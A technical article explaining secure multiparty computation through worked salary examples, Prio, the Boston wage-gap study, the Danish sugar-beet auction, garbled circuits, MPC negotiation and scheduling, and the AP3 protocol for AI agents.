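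A single coordinator can add the salaries without seeing them if the colleagues mask them with random numbers that cancel in the total. Each pair of colleagues agrees on a random number, which one adds to their salary and the other subtracts from theirs. Each colleague then sends the coordinator only the result.

| | Salary | Mask with 1 | Mask with 2 | Mask with 3 | Mask with 4 | Mask with 5 | Sent |
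|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague 1 | 52 | | +340 | +905 | +118 | +672 | 87 |
| Colleague 2 | 61 | −340 | | +451 | +730 | +86 | 988 |
| Colleague 3 | 58 | −905 | −451 | | +269 | +594 | 565 |
| Colleague 4 | 75 | −118 | −730 | −269 | | +823 | 781 |
| Colleague 5 | 104 | −672 | −86 | −594 | −823 | | 929 |

The numbers the coordinator receives add up to 3,350, which is 350 modulo 1,000. The masks cancel because each is added once and subtracted once.

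Bonawitz and colleagues published a protocol of this kind in 2017 for federated learning, in which many phones help train a shared model without handing over their data. Each phone has to mask a long list of numbers, so each pair of phones agrees on one short random seed and expands it into as many masks as it needs. *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021) explains that pairs typically get these seeds from a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret by exchanging public messages.

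Phones often lose their connection, and a missing participant leaves masks that don't cancel. Suppose the third colleague goes offline before sending 565. The other four numbers add up to 785, but those four people earn 292 between them. The difference of 493 comes from the masks they shared with him (905 + 451 − 269 − 594). To prepare for this, every participant splits the secret behind their masks with Shamir's scheme and gives the pieces to the others. The remaining colleagues send their pieces of his secret to the coordinator, which rebuilds the four masks and subtracts 493.

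This recovery can expose the third colleague's salary if he was only slow. The coordinator already knows his masks, so when his 565 arrives, it can add back 493 and get 1,058, which reveals his salary of 58. A dishonest coordinator could do the same by pretending that he had dropped out. *FederBoost* (2020) describes how Bonawitz and colleagues dealt with this. Every participant adds another mask, which they keep private, and splits that one into pieces too. The coordinator requests pieces of the secret behind the shared masks if a participant has dropped out, or pieces of the private mask if they have submitted a number. Honest participants never give it both for the same person.

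A coordinator could still try to get both secrets by telling some colleagues that the third has dropped out and others that he hasn't. Suppose each of the five holds one piece of each secret, and any three pieces are enough to rebuild it. The coordinator needs six pieces, but five honest colleagues will supply only one piece each. If one of them colludes and supplies both pieces, the coordinator gets all six. Participants can prevent this by comparing signed lists of who has dropped out before they answer. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a simpler safeguard for a related protocol, in which the participants who help remove masks refuse if the list of dropouts is longer than an agreed limit.

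Recovery also takes time. According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), rebuilding masks is a major limit on the speed of the 2017 protocol. *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) found that running time rises rapidly with the share of participants who drop out. If too few remain to rebuild the secrets, the coordinator can't compute a total. Participants can also lie about their salaries, since the masks hide false numbers as well as true ones, and the coordinator can announce a false total.

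### Adding encrypted salaries

The coordinator can also add encrypted salaries without decrypting them. Pascal Paillier published a widely used scheme for such additively homomorphic encryption in 1999. The person who will decrypt the total, the key holder, picks two secret prime numbers and publishes their product, N. Real primes have hundreds of digits, but 17 and 23 are enough for an example. They give N = 391 and N² = 152,881. To encrypt a salary x, a colleague draws a random number r and computes

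c = (1 + N·x) · rᴺ, modulo N²

The first colleague draws 12 and turns her 52 into 36,625. With 3, 18, 8 and 6 as their random numbers, the others get 149,033, 121,517, 139,738 and 124,879. The coordinator multiplies all five modulo 152,881 and gets 86,516, which is an encryption of 350. Multiplication adds the salaries because

(1 + N·a)(1 + N·b) = 1 + N·(a + b) + N²·ab

and the last term disappears modulo N².

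To decrypt the total, the key holder needs 176, the smallest number divisible by both 17 − 1 and 23 − 1. With primes of realistic size, nobody who sees only N can feasibly find the corresponding number. Raising 86,516 to the power of 176 removes the random numbers and leaves 83,284, which is 1 + 391 × 213. Dividing 213 by 176 modulo 391 gives the total, 350. Without the random numbers, anyone could discover a salary by encrypting every plausible value and seeing which result matched.

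The coordinator and the key holder could together decrypt every salary, but a dishonest coordinator may also be able to trick the key holder into revealing one. It can take the fifth colleague's encrypted salary, multiply it by an encryption of 200, and present the result as the total. The key holder decrypts a plausible total of 304 and reports it. The coordinator then subtracts 200 to get the salary.

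The colleagues can guard against both problems by dividing the key among several people, so that a minimum number of them must take part in every decryption. Before helping to decrypt the result, each key holder can check that the coordinator multiplied all five encrypted salaries. This takes extra work, and *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation* describes one such scheme as impractical for large-scale machine learning because every participant has to help create the key and decrypt the result.

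A colleague who drops out causes no trouble, since the coordinator multiplies whichever encrypted numbers it has. If only one person holds the key and that person drops out, nobody can decrypt the total. Dividing the key among several people avoids this as long as enough of them remain. Encryption does not stop a colleague from submitting a false salary.

The table shows how many messages, including any key exchange, are needed before somebody knows the total. It also shows who would have to collude to learn one person's salary.

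| Method | Messages for n participants | Messages for five | Who could expose a salary together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | n | 5 | The person's two neighbors |
| Additive sharing, three servers | 3n + 3 | 18 | All three servers |
| Canceling masks | 7n | 35 | The coordinator and three colleagues, or just one if it can also lie about dropouts |
| Encryption, one key holder | 2n + 1 | 11 | The coordinator and the key holder |

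The ring needs the fewest messages, but participants must send them one after another. If each of 1,000 participants took a minute, computing the total would take nearly 17 hours. With canceling masks, everyone can send at the same time, but one of each participant's messages contains encrypted pieces for all the others, so 1,000 participants would send almost a million sets of pieces. *Secure Weighted Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) mentions an improved version in which each participant exchanges pieces with only some of the others.

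### Checking a number that nobody can see

All four methods hide absurd inputs as well as honest ones. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh give the example of a company that counts how many phones have a certain app. Each phone should submit 0 or 1, but the app's developer could submit a huge number to make the app look popular. Prio prevents this by making every participant prove that their hidden number is in the permitted range.

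Suppose the colleagues agree that salaries must lie between 0 and 255. The fifth colleague writes 104 in binary as 01101000, which stands for 64 + 32 + 8, and splits each of the eight digits into shares. A server can turn its shares of the digits into a share of the salary by multiplying them by 128, 64, 32 and so on, and adding the results. If every digit is really 0 or 1, the salary can't exceed 255.

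A digit b is 0 or 1 exactly when b × (b − 1) = 0, provided the servers calculate modulo a prime. Servers can add shares on their own, but multiplying hidden numbers takes communication. Prio therefore has the participant do the multiplications and prove that they are correct:

1. The colleague finds a polynomial f that takes the values of the eight digits at the points 1 to 8, and a polynomial g that takes the values of the digits minus 1 at the same points. He gives both a random value at 0, which keeps the later checks from revealing anything about the digits.
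2. He multiplies them to get h = f × g, and sends each server a share of h and of the two random values.
3. Each server computes its own shares of f and g from the shares it holds.
4. The servers pick a random point r, which the colleague can't predict, and check together whether f(r) × g(r) = h(r).
5. They also check that h is 0 at the points 1 to 8.

Suppose he cheats by using 5 as one of the digits. The product at that point is 5 × 4 = 20, so the correct h fails the last check. If he sends a false h instead, it can match f × g at no more than 16 points, because h has degree at most 16. With a prime close to 2⁶⁴, the chance that the servers pick one of those points is less than one in a quintillion.

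The check is fast enough for large systems. In Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh's tests with five servers around the world, Prio processed private sums 5.7 times more slowly than a system with no privacy protection. A system using conventional zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, was 267 times slower than the unprotected one. A participant's device needed 26 milliseconds of computation for a survey with 434 true-or-false questions.

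Prio keeps the inputs secret as long as one server is honest, even if all the others collude with many participants. But it guarantees a correct total only if every server is honest. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh accept this because protecting the result against dishonest servers would weaken privacy and slow the system down, and because the operators of a few known servers are easier to replace than millions of participants. The range check also doesn't detect false numbers within the permitted range, so the fifth colleague could still claim to earn 200.

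### Turning Prio into an internet standard

Engineers are turning Prio into common specifications so that companies can run compatible servers. In *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions*, Barnes, Cook and colleagues (2026) define a faster version called Prio3, with variants for counts, sums, lists of sums and histograms. In January 2026, they halved the number of hidden values that a range check needs and made the check efficient for any upper limit. For example, it can enforce a limit of 200 by giving the first binary digit a weight of 73 instead of 128, so that all the weights add up to 200.

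Another specification, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), describes how participants and servers communicate. Engineers from Divvi Up, Cloudflare and Mozilla began work on it in 2021, according to Divvi Up's *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol*. The current draft requires exactly two servers, a leader and a helper. Each participant encrypts one share for each server and sends both to the leader, which forwards the helper's share without being able to read it, so the participant needs to contact only one server.

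The servers must also count each submission only once. If an attacker could get the fifth colleague's salary counted twice, the total would rise from 350 to 454, and the difference of 104 would reveal the salary. Every submission therefore has a random identification number, and the servers reject any submission whose identification number they have already processed.

Neither specification had final approval by the end of October 2026. Version 22 of *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (2026), from August, went to a vote of the IRTF's steering group on October 18, and three members had recorded no objection by October 29, according to the IRTF's record. The IRTF is the research counterpart of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. Geoghegan and colleagues' draft reached version 20 on October 21, but it can't become a standard until the specification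 of Prio3 is final. Software developers can already use public implementations of Prio3, including one from Cloudflare.

### The Boston wage-gap study

Employers in Boston have used secure multiparty computation (MPC) since 2015 to measure pay gaps by gender and ethnicity. The Boston Women's Workforce Council had persuaded companies to support such a study in principle, but the companies worried about the legal and commercial risks of sharing payroll data. According to Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues (2024), in *PETs in Practice*, the outside organizations the council asked to hold the data also feared lawsuits. Researchers at Boston University then offered a protocol that didn't require anyone to hold the data.

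The university ran the server, and the council received the result. Each company entered its total pay by gender, ethnicity and job category, so even the hidden inputs did not contain individual salaries. For each figure, the company's web browser then did the following:

1. It drew a random mask and added it to the figure, modulo 2⁶⁴.
2. It sent the masked figure to the university.
3. It encrypted the mask with the council's public key and sent that to the university as well.

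The university added up the masked figures. The council downloaded this sum and the encrypted masks, decrypted the masks, and subtracted their total from the sum to get the true total. This is additive secret sharing with two shares, the mask and the masked figure. The two organizations can read a company's data only by combining their shares.

Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, argue that this is safe enough because both organizations want the study to succeed and have no reason to collude. Himmelsbach and colleagues add that collusion would damage the organizations' reputations and expose them to legal claims. These are reasonable grounds for trust, but not a mathematical guarantee. The two organizations are in the same city and are partners in the same project. If both kept their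 records, a court that could compel both to hand them over could reconstruct the payrolls.

Lapets and colleagues report that 40 to 70 employers took part in the study's 2015 and 2016 rounds. Brown's *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code* describes a report based on payroll data for 112,600 employees, in which women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned. In 2017, the study grew to 114 companies with 166,705 employees, about 16% of Greater Boston's workforce. For every dollar white men earned, white women earned 75 cents, Asian women 71, Black women 52 and Hispanic women 49. Lapets and colleagues note that the gender gap was larger than official estimates had suggested.

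The council has continued to collect data, and Boston University's *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023) reports that the gender gap narrowed sharply. Employers choose whether to take part, so changes between rounds may partly reflect which companies joined. According to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*, the university's technology now also supports wage reporting under a Massachusetts law.

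### What the designers learned about usability

Getting from the idea to the first use took two years, and Himmelsbach and colleagues attribute much of that time to explaining the protocol to companies and adapting it to their computers. The calculation itself was easy, and Lapets and colleagues had more trouble with incompatible browsers, human errors and scheduling data collection.

The designers chose a protocol that assumes the university and the council will follow the rules. A protocol that withstood malicious behavior would have offered stronger protection, but managers without technical training had to be able to understand and approve the design. The designers' diagram for companies used only two contributors and showed that the masks cancel when the council subtracts one total from the other.

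Companies needed only a web browser, where they could paste their figures into a form that looked like a spreadsheet. They could submit at any time during a window of about two weeks, and only the university's server had to stay online throughout. A company could correct a mistake by submitting again, which replaced its old figures. The council had to settle its questions beforehand, because it couldn't add new ones during a session.

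The need for privacy also made it harder to find out where users struggled, because ordinary website tracking tools could have undermined it. Qin, Lapets and colleagues solved this in *From Usability to Secure Computing and Back Again* by using MPC to collect the usage statistics as well. Without tracking individual companies, they then compared the original website with an improved version.

Mistakes that nobody notices in time are the hardest problem, because the server operator can't check the submissions for suspicious figures. In March 2018, the same team ran a study for Boston's chamber of commerce on how much nine companies spent with local minority-owned businesses. The software accepted numbers only up to 2³² − 1, or about 4.3 billion, and one company's true figure was higher. The designers used MPC to convert all the existing shares to a larger modulus, 2⁴⁰, without seeing any of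 the inputs. The episode still revealed that one company's figure was above 4.3 billion, although anyone could have inferred this from its public earnings reports.

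## Comparisons, auctions and negotiations on encrypted preferences

Hidden salaries are easy to add because their shares, masks or encrypted forms can be combined into those of the total. Auctions, price negotiations and scheduling also need comparisons. An auctioneer has to find out which bid is higher, and a scheduler which time slot suits the group best. In 1982, Andrew Yao posed the problem of comparing two hidden numbers, using the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth.

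### The millionaires' problem, gate by gate

Suppose Alice and Bob each have between 0 and 3 million and want to know whether Alice is richer. Two binary digits are enough for each fortune. Alice has 3 million, or 11 in binary, and Bob has 2 million, or 10. Call her digits a₁ and a₀ and his b₁ and b₀. Alice is richer if a₁ is larger than b₁, or if those two are equal and a₀ is larger than b₀. Five gates can calculate this, each of which takes two bits and gives one:

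| Gate | Gives 1 if | Bits in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₀ is 1 and b₀ is 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 2 | a₁ is 1 and b₁ is 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 3 | a₁ equals b₁ | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Gates 1 and 3 both give 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Gate 2 or gate 4 gives 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |

Yao's solution, which cryptographers usually date to 1986, is a garbled circuit. Alice disguises every bit in the calculation, and Bob carries it out without knowing what the bits are:

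1. For each input digit and each gate's result, Alice draws two random labels, one to stand for 0 and the other for 1.
2. For each gate, she prepares four rows, one for each combination of input bits. In each row, she encrypts the label of the correct result, using the two input labels together as the key. She then shuffles the rows.
3. She sends Bob the shuffled rows and the labels for her own two digits. The labels are random, so he can't tell which bits they stand for.
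4. Bob obtains the labels for his digits by oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a sender offers two messages and the receiver gets one of them. The sender doesn't find out which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the other.
5. At each gate, Bob now has one label per input, and this pair opens only one row. The label inside is an input for a later gate.
6. Alice tells Bob what the two possible labels of the last gate mean, and he tells her the answer.

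For gate 1, suppose Alice draws 31 and 77 for a₀, 58 and 12 for b₀, and 90 and 45 for the result, where the first label of each pair stands for 0. Before shuffling, her rows are:

| a₀ | b₀ | Key | Label inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 31 and 58 | 90 |
| 0 | 1 | 31 and 12 | 90 |
| 1 | 0 | 77 and 58 | 45 |
| 1 | 1 | 77 and 12 | 90 |

Bob receives only the encrypted contents of the last column. He has 77 from Alice and 58 from the oblivious transfer, so he can open the third row and get 45, but he doesn't know that 45 stands for 1. He gets, say, 63 from gate 2 and 18 from gate 3. He uses 45 and 18 to open a row of gate 4 and get 84, then uses 63 and 84 to open a row of gate 5 and get 27. Alice has told him that 27 means she is richer. Real labels are typically 128 bits long, so he can't guess the ones he doesn't have.

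Without oblivious transfer, Alice or Bob would learn too much. If Bob asked for the labels he needed, Alice would learn his fortune. If she sent him both labels for each of his digits, he could run the circuit as if he had 0, 1, 2 and 3 million and see at which amount the answer changed.

This version assumes that Alice and Bob are both honest-but-curious. A malicious Alice could garble a different circuit, such as one that returns one of Bob's digits. One remedy is for Alice to prepare many garbled copies and for Bob to open and check a random selection before using the rest.

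Each additional digit adds four gates, so comparing two 32-digit numbers takes 125 gates. A computer can garble and evaluate that many gates in far less than a second.

### Why comparing costs more than adding

When more than two people take part, they can secret-share their numbers among servers, which can add them without exchanging messages.

Multiplication requires the servers to exchange a round of messages. Shamir's scheme encodes each hidden number as a line and gives each server one point on it. If the servers multiply their points for two numbers, the products lie on a parabola, so recovering the result takes three servers instead of two. To get back to a line, each server splits its product into new shares and sends them to the others.

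A comparison takes many multiplications, because it depends on a number's digits and the shares don't show them. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues (2009) explain one solution in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?*. To find out whether 104 is at least as large as 75, the servers calculate 128 + 104 − 75 = 157. In binary, the digit worth 128 is 1, which means yes. With the numbers reversed, they would get 99, and that digit would be 0. The servers can obtain shares of 157 without exchanging messages, but they have to extract the digit:

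1. They create a secret random number and hold each of its binary digits in shares.
2. They subtract it from 157 and publish the difference, which looks random.
3. They add the random number back digit by digit, using shares, and reveal only the digit worth 128.

Each carry depends on two digits and the previous carry, so the last step needs a chain of multiplications. Bogetoft and colleagues shortened this chain to fewer than ten rounds of messages for 32-digit numbers. *Privacy preserving solution of DCOPs by mediation* (Kogan, Tassa and Grinshpoun, 2023) uses another method, which takes 15 rounds and 279ℓ + 5 multiplications for numbers with ℓ binary digits, or 8,654 multiplications for 31 digits. A good protocol therefore uses addition wherever it can and makes as few comparisons as possible.

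### The Danish sugar-beet auction

Danish farmers used this approach in January 2008 to trade contracts for growing sugar beet. Bogetoft and colleagues, who built the system, believe it was the first large-scale practical use of MPC. The contracts gave farmers the right to deliver a certain amount of beet to Danisco, the only processor in the country. After the European Union cut its support for sugar beet, production had to move to the farms where it was most profitable, so the farmers needed a national market for the contracts.

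Danisco was an unsuitable auctioneer because bids reveal a farm's productivity and financial health. The company was renegotiating its contracts with the farmers and could have used this information against them. Even if it never did, farmers might have bid differently for fear that it would. The growers' association, DKS, couldn't run the auction alone because Danisco administered the contracts and in some cases held them as security for farmers' debts. An outside consultancy would have been expensive, and both sides would still have had to agree on its security rules.

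Danisco, DKS and the research project therefore each ran one server. Every bidder stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, in ERCIM News, gives the example of a bid to buy 300 tons at up to 400 kroner and 100 tons at up to 700. The bidder's computer split the quantities into shares and encrypted them for the servers.

The servers looked for the market-clearing price, at which total demand comes closest to total supply. They first added up demand and supply at every price. As the price rises, demand falls and supply grows, so they could then use binary search. They compared the two totals at the middle price, continued in the upper half if demand was larger and in the lower half if it wasn't, and repeated this until one price remained. With 4,000 prices, this takes about 12 comparisons. The servers could safely reveal each result,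 because anyone who knows the final price can work out how every comparison went. At the end, they revealed how much each bidder would trade at that price. If demand and supply didn't match exactly, they also revealed some bids that helped to settle the price.

The auction's 1,229 bidders submitted bids containing about nine million numbers and traded about 25,000 tons of production rights. ERCIM News reports a computing time of about thirty minutes. This figure is rough because Bogetoft and colleagues chose not to time the real auction, as they had not told participants they would. In tests with random bids, decrypting the shares took longer than the search once there were about 500 bidders. An auction of a single item would be harder to scale, because finding the highest of 1,229 bids takes 1,228 comparisons.

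The designers also considered a less demanding method without MPC, in which one organization would shuffle the encrypted bids and another would decrypt them without knowing whose they were. They rejected it because even anonymous bids show how much farmers would trade at other prices, which would help a monopolist set its terms.

The chosen system kept bids secret from any single organization, but any two could have combined their shares to read every bid. The designers judged this acceptable because none of the three seriously suspected the others of cheating, and none wanted responsibility for storing the bids. In a survey after bidding, 78% of the farmers who answered agreed that it was important to keep their bids confidential.

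### Negotiating over several issues

An auction settles one price, while many negotiations cover several issues at once. Cryptography can hide each side's limits, but *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) points out that the other side can still learn about them from how quickly an agent answers and how much it concedes with each offer. Running the whole search for an agreement inside the secure computation hides the offers.

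Sakuma, Okuhara and Kawachi (2025) do this in *Scalability Evaluation of Secure Computations for Multi-Issue Negotiation*. In their model, an agreement is a list of yes-or-no decisions. Each "yes" uses part of a common budget and has a private value for each participant, and the aim is the highest total value within the budget. Suppose two departments have a budget of 4 million and three possible projects:

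| Project | Cost in millions | Value to department 1 | Value to department 2 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Three servers, which Sakuma and colleagues call mediators, share the coordinator's job. The first proposes agreements, and the other two hold one share each of every participant's values:

1. The first mediator starts with a random agreement that fits the budget.
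2. It proposes a new agreement by reversing one decision chosen at random.
3. The other two check on shares whether the proposal fits the budget, and calculate its total value.
4. They compare this hidden total with the current one and keep one of the two agreements, without revealing which.
5. After a fixed number of steps, they reveal the final agreement and its total value.

The simplest rule, hill climbing, keeps a proposal only if it is better than the current one, so the search can get stuck. If the departments start with project A, adding B or C would exceed the budget, and dropping A would lower the total value from 10 to 0. Hill climbing therefore stays with A, although B and C together are worth 14 and both departments would prefer them.

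Simulated annealing avoids this by sometimes accepting a worse agreement, often at first and more rarely later. The standard rule accepts a loss of size Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. Exponentials take a lot of computation on shares, so the mediators instead draw a hidden random number between 0 and 1 and accept the worse agreement if the number is below a threshold set in advance for each temperature. This takes little more computation than a comparison, but at a given temperature it makes a large loss as likely to be accepted as a small one.

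An earlier protocol by Fujita, Ito and Klein hid the participants' individual values but showed every proposal and its total, from which participants could infer one another's preferences. The new protocol hides these too. In a test with 17 participants and simulated annealing, this increased the running time from 677 seconds to 10,659 seconds, or almost three hours, and the data exchanged from 71 gigabytes to 2.3 terabytes. Sakuma and colleagues ran everything on one laptop, so these times include no network delays. Sending 2.3 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about five hours.

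They estimate that running time grows roughly with the square of the number of participants, but their detailed timings suggest faster growth at the upper end. The steps they timed took 15 times as long with 16 participants as with 8, while quadratic growth would make them take four times as long. Most of the increase came from generating random numbers, which took 70% of the time with 16 participants. Some of the slowdown may be due to the limits of a single laptop. The experiments don't show how close the final agreements came to the best possible ones.

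The two mediators that hold the shares can recover every participant's values if they collude, so they need to belong to organizations with little reason to do so, as in the sugar-beet auction.

### Scheduling by mediators who see neither inputs nor results

Everyone in a negotiation learns the final agreement, but when people schedule meetings or divide up tasks, each person may need to know only their own part. Kogan and colleagues' system, MD-Max-Sum, reveals only that part to each participant and none of the schedule to the mediators.

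Each pair of participants whose choices affect each other has a list of costs, one for every combination. Suppose Ann and Ben share a meeting room, and each needs it at ten or eleven:

| | Ben at ten | Ben at eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Ann at ten | 9 | 2 |
| Ann at eleven | 4 | 9 |

The mediators run an existing algorithm called Max-Sum, which finds the lowest cost that each choice could lead to. For Ann, ten o'clock can cost as little as 2 and eleven as little as 4, so she takes ten. For Ben, the figures are 4 and 2, so he takes eleven. If Ben also shares equipment with Carl, the calculation has to include what each of Ben's choices would cost the two of them. In general, the figure for Ann's choice x is

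R(x) = min over y of [C(x, y) + Q(y)]

where C(x, y) is the cost if Ben chooses y, and Q(y) is the sum of the figures for y from Ben's other connections. The mediators update these figures a fixed number of times. For each participant, they then add up the figures from all connections, and the choice with the lowest total wins.

The mediators calculate on shares throughout. The additions require no communication, but finding the smaller of two hidden numbers takes 16 rounds of messages. At the end, Ann collects shares of her own totals from enough mediators, combines them to recover the totals and picks the option with the lowest one. She sees the totals for all her options, so besides learning her time slot, she may learn something about other people's costs.

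With five mediators, any three could rebuild the inputs, so the system is safe as long as no majority colludes. The mediators could also learn who deals with whom by seeing which pairs have a cost list. To prevent this, participants can submit lists of zeros for pairs that have no connection. Kogan and colleagues prove that the zeros don't change the result, but the extra lists make the computation longer.

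For 24 participants with five options each, ten updates take about 110,000 comparisons to find the smaller of two numbers if the connections are hidden. In tests with five mediators in one data center, each comparison took 4.5 milliseconds, so running them one after another would take more than eight minutes. With 13 mediators, each comparison took 19.3 milliseconds. Putting the mediators in different cities would add more delay than adding mediators did. If each round of communication took 50 milliseconds, a single comparison would take 0.8 seconds, so the mediators would have to run many at once.

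Kogan and colleagues tested scheduling with three people, two of whom attended each meeting, and eight possible slots. The system reached the 30-minute limit at 15 meetings with connections hidden, but could handle 23 without that protection. An earlier system, PC-SyncBB, also resists collusion and always finds the best solution, but it could handle only nine meetings. Max-Sum doesn't guarantee the best solution. In further tests on random problems, its solutions improved sharply over the first ten updates and then fluctuated.

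In the *CalBench* tests, the fixed protocols that revealed almost nothing failed to schedule many of the meetings. MD-Max-Sum avoids this because the mediators can take all the hidden costs into account. It also lets participants go offline once they have submitted their shares, though the strictest setting needs every mediator to stay online. With five mediators, the participants could choose a setting that tolerates the loss of two, but then any two could collude to read the inputs.

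### Giving these tools to AI agents

A language-model agent can call a cryptographic protocol as a tool, much as it would a calculator, instead of running the protocol itself. The Agent Privacy-Preserving Protocol (AP3), from the security company Silence Laboratories, is an attempt to standardize this. It extends Agent2Agent, an open standard that Google introduced in 2025 for agents from different companies to find each other and exchange tasks.

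The project's documentation, mainly AP3's *Architecture* and AP3's *Directives*, describes the following steps:

1. One agent reads the other's agent card, a file that describes the agent and what it can do, and checks that both support AP3 and the same operation.
2. It sends a signed request that names the type of operation, the participants and an expiry time.
3. The other agent checks the request and confirms it.
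4. The two sides exchange encrypted data and compute the result.
5. One agent sends the result to the other, which verifies it.

AP3's *Operations* lists three types of computation. Private set intersection finds the entries that two lists have in common without revealing the rest. Private information retrieval lets someone query a database without its owner learning what they asked for. Secure function evaluation computes an agreed function of both sides' inputs, and could be used to compare two reservation prices.

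In Bizouati-Kennedy's *Banks Won't Hand Their Data to Another Bank's Agent* (2026), Jay Prakash, the company's chief executive, says, "The agents handle the intent; the cryptography handles the secret." In the salary example, the fifth colleague's agent would agree with the others to compute an average, and separate software would take the 104 from his payroll file and pass it to the protocol. His agent would see only the 70. As with AgentCrypt's approved tools, this works only if the language model never reads the salary.

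The model can still agree to the wrong computation, such as one that returns the salary itself. *Silence Laboratories wins Accenture Tech Next Challenge 2026* (Pande, 2026) describes a safeguard in which developers write a function in an ordinary programming language, AP3 converts it into a circuit, and each organization checks the circuit against its own rules before it runs.

The software offers less than these descriptions suggest. Version 1.2.3 of AP3's *Agent Privacy-Preserving Protocol* includes private set intersection and describes other cryptographic operations as future additions. Two banks could use it to find customers who appear on both their risk lists, but it has no ready-made operation for checking whether a buyer's limit is at least as high as a seller's. The roadmap from LF Decentralized Trust Labs, which hosts the project, places private pricing and negotiation in its second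 phase, and custom functions and formal verification in its third. Comments in one code sample in AP3's documentation describe it as formally verified, but the sample has only a placeholder instead of the code.

Neither the software page nor the roadmap cites an independent security audit or performance test. The project won a competition run by the consulting firm Accenture, but that does not replace an audit. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) lists four official example extensions to Agent2Agent, and AP3 is not among them. The cryptography behind private set intersection is well established, so the open questions are mostly about this implementation and how agents use it.

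Agent cards are another weakness. According to *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of Agent2Agent, agents write their own cards and don't have to sign them. An agent can therefore claim to hold a bank's risk list when it doesn't. AP3's encryption would protect the exchange but wouldn't show that the list is genuine.

### Preferences that do not fit into a circuit

All of these protocols need numbers or fixed categories as inputs. A buyer can submit a limit of 80, but there is no obvious way to encode "I'd pay more if the transfer were quick, unless my partner objects" in a circuit. A circuit also has a fixed size and must compute both branches of every "if", because skipping one would reveal whether the condition was true.

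The circuit grows quickly when preferences depend on each other. Sakuma and colleagues assume that the values of separate decisions add up, so ten decisions require ten values per participant. If the value of each decision could depend on all the others, a participant might have to supply 1,024 values, one for every combination.

A language model on the participant's own device could turn a conversation into numbers and pass only those to the protocol. The cryptography would protect the numbers, but the quality of the result would depend on how well the model understood the participant, and in *Project Swap* that understanding was limited after short chats. A model in sealed hardware can read everyone's text, if the participants accept weaker guarantees than cryptography gives.

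### Leaving with the result

A participant may also quit as soon as it learns the result, before the other participant does. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 80, a seller would accept 40, and their protocol returns the midpoint of 60. The buyer can work out the seller's limit from the 60 and her own 80. If she learns the result first, she can pretend her connection failed and then bargain directly, knowing that he would accept 40, while he has learned nothing about her limit. Bob has this advantage in Yao's protocol because he finishes the calculation and has to tell Alice the answer.

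Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties can't always prevent this. His proof concerns a joint coin toss. Neither party can predict the outcome before the first message, and both know it after the last. At some point in between, one of them can predict it better than the other, and can quit if the outcome looks unfavorable. In a protocol with r rounds, a cheater can shift the odds by at least an amount proportional to 1/r, so adding rounds can reduce the advantage but not remove it.

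The result doesn't apply to every function. In 2008, Gordon, Hazay, Katz and Lindell showed that two parties can solve the millionaires' problem with complete fairness if the range of possible fortunes is small enough. For other functions, having several servers helps if most of them are honest. In the sugar-beet auction, any two servers could open the final result, so the third couldn't keep it from them by quitting at the last step. The third server could still have stopped the auction earlier, because multiplying hidden numbers required all three servers.

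An honest majority helps only if the protocol uses it. *Two-party Private Set Intersection with an Untrusted Third Party* assumes at most one of three parties is malicious, but its protocol still lets one party take the result and leave before the others learn anything. Participants can discourage this by paying deposits that a quitter loses. The deposit has to be worth more than the information, and someone has to decide whether a participant quit on purpose or lost the connection.

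## What a correct answer still reveals about individual inputs

A buyer who learns the midpoint price can work out the seller's limit, whether she leaves early or stays. Even the ideal third party would let her do this, because it would give her the same price. Ah-Fat and Huth (2020), in *Two and Three-Party Digital Goods Auctions*, observe that any sensible secure computation reveals something about its inputs. How much it reveals depends on the function and on what the reader of the result already knows.

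### Subtracting what you know

Anyone who sees a total can subtract the inputs they know. If two colleagues total their salaries, each can work out the other's, and in a group of five, four can pool their salaries to work out the fifth. A colleague who has seen two other pay slips on the office printer can subtract those as well, without anyone's help.

Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, measured this leakage for average salaries, with the Boston wage-gap study in mind. They count it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. If salaries are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a total reveals on average

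½ log₂((n + 1)/n) bits

about one person's salary. Here n is the number of other people in the total whose salaries the attacker doesn't know. For the five colleagues, the formula gives:

| Colleagues who pool their salaries | Others who hide the target's salary | Information revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.21 bits |
| 2 | 2 | 0.29 bits |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 bits |
| 4 | 0 | The exact salary |

*On the generic structures of the protocols for quantum auction* (Sandhu, Mishra and Pathak, 2026) gives similar figures for private numbers that are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. An outsider who sees only the total learns 0.721 bits about each number when two people take part, 0.163 bits with five and 0.015 bits with fifty. A number in that range holds about 6.6 bits, so a five-person total reveals about 2.5% of the information in each number.

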